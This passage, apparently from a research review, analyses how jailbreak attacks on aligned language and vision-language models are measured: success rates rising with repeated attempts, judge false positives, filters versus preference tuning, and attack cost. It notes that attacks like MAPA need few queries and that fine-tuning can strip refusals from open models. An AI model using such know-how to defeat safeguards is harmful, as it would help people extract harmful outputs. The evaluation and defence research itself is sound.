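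$$1 - \text{ASR}(N) = \mathbb{E}\big[(1-p)^N\big] \approx c\,N^{-a}$$

with constants $a$ and $c$. If $a = 0.5$, for example, the attacker needs 100 times as many attempts to cut the share of resistant requests to a tenth.

*Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that real results follow a clean power law, and attributes an apparent speed-up at high $N$ to the limited size of the datasets. A tester who wants to know the success rate after 10,000 attempts should therefore measure it directly instead of extrapolating from 100.

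Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to report a false success. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers and its errors are independent, it would report a false success on about 40% of requests after 50 attempts. MAPA is open to this problem because, in the standard tests, the same automatic judge decided when to stop and whether the attack had worked. Nasr and colleagues had people read the answers marked as successful, which removes most of these errors.

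### Commercial models in 2026

Some attacks on current commercial models are also adaptive, such as the one Zhang, Hu and colleagues fitted to the responses of GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Such results measure the weaknesses of a whole deployed system, but they can't isolate the effect of preference tuning. That requires a comparison with the same model before tuning, which the public can't access.

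A deployed system may also have filters, hidden instructions and account monitoring, so an attack's success rate doesn't show how much preference tuning contributes. Suppose an attack gets harmful answers to 4% of requests. The model might comply with 40% of requests while a filter blocks 90% of the harmful answers, or it might comply with 8% while a filter blocks half. The preference tuning would be much better in the second case, but an outside tester would see 4% in both.

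Developers' system cards, which describe a model's safety tests, have the same limitation unless they report results before and after preference tuning with the other safeguards switched off. A low attack success rate in a system card is still useful to customers, who need to know how the complete product behaves, but researchers can't tell from it which safeguard is responsible.

It is also unclear whether adversarial training would suit the largest models. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes it as robust in practice but says it scales poorly with model size, doesn't protect against other kinds of attack and makes models less accurate on ordinary inputs. Defences with mathematical guarantees usually cover only changes smaller than a person could notice, and they need a lot of extra computation.

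### Does it help to make attacks more expensive?

A defence may be worth having even if a skilled attacker can break it, because many people who try to misuse a chatbot will give up after a few refusals. Nasr and colleagues defeated every filter they tested but still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers. The same reasoning should apply to preference tuning, which blocks nearly all the plain requests in published tests.

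Athalye and colleagues take a stricter view and don't consider one model more robust than another just because attacking it takes ten seconds instead of one. Nasr and colleagues similarly say that a defence breakable in a day on a GPU cluster doesn't offer the kind of security that cryptography does. Both are right about what a developer can claim, but making attacks take more time and computation may still help in practice.

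The value of this resistance depends on who runs the model. A company that hosts a VLM can limit queries and close suspicious accounts, so requiring 10,000 attempts instead of ten could stop many attackers. If tuning cut every small per-attempt chance of success to a tenth, an attacker would need about ten times as many attempts for the same overall chance of success. But MAPA uses only 16 to 34 queries, which could look like normal use over an afternoon.

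An attacker who has downloaded the weights faces no such limits. They can also train the model further, which is easier than optimising images. Qi and colleagues found with Llama 2 Chat that a little further training can remove most refusals. Resistance to white-box image attacks therefore matters most when the attacker knows the weights but someone else runs the model, as when a company builds a product on an open VLM.

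The ASR is also a poor measure of how much effort an attack takes. Adversary-aware DPO lowered the share of requests that one attack could break from 33% to 0.5%. Some requests may have become impossible to break and others may take only a few more steps, so the drop doesn't show that the attack requires 66 times as much effort. To support a claim about effort, a developer would have to report how many steps or queries the attacker needs to reach the same success rate before and after tuning. Even that measure is harder to interpret for universal images, because an attacker can reuse one image across many requests after a single search.
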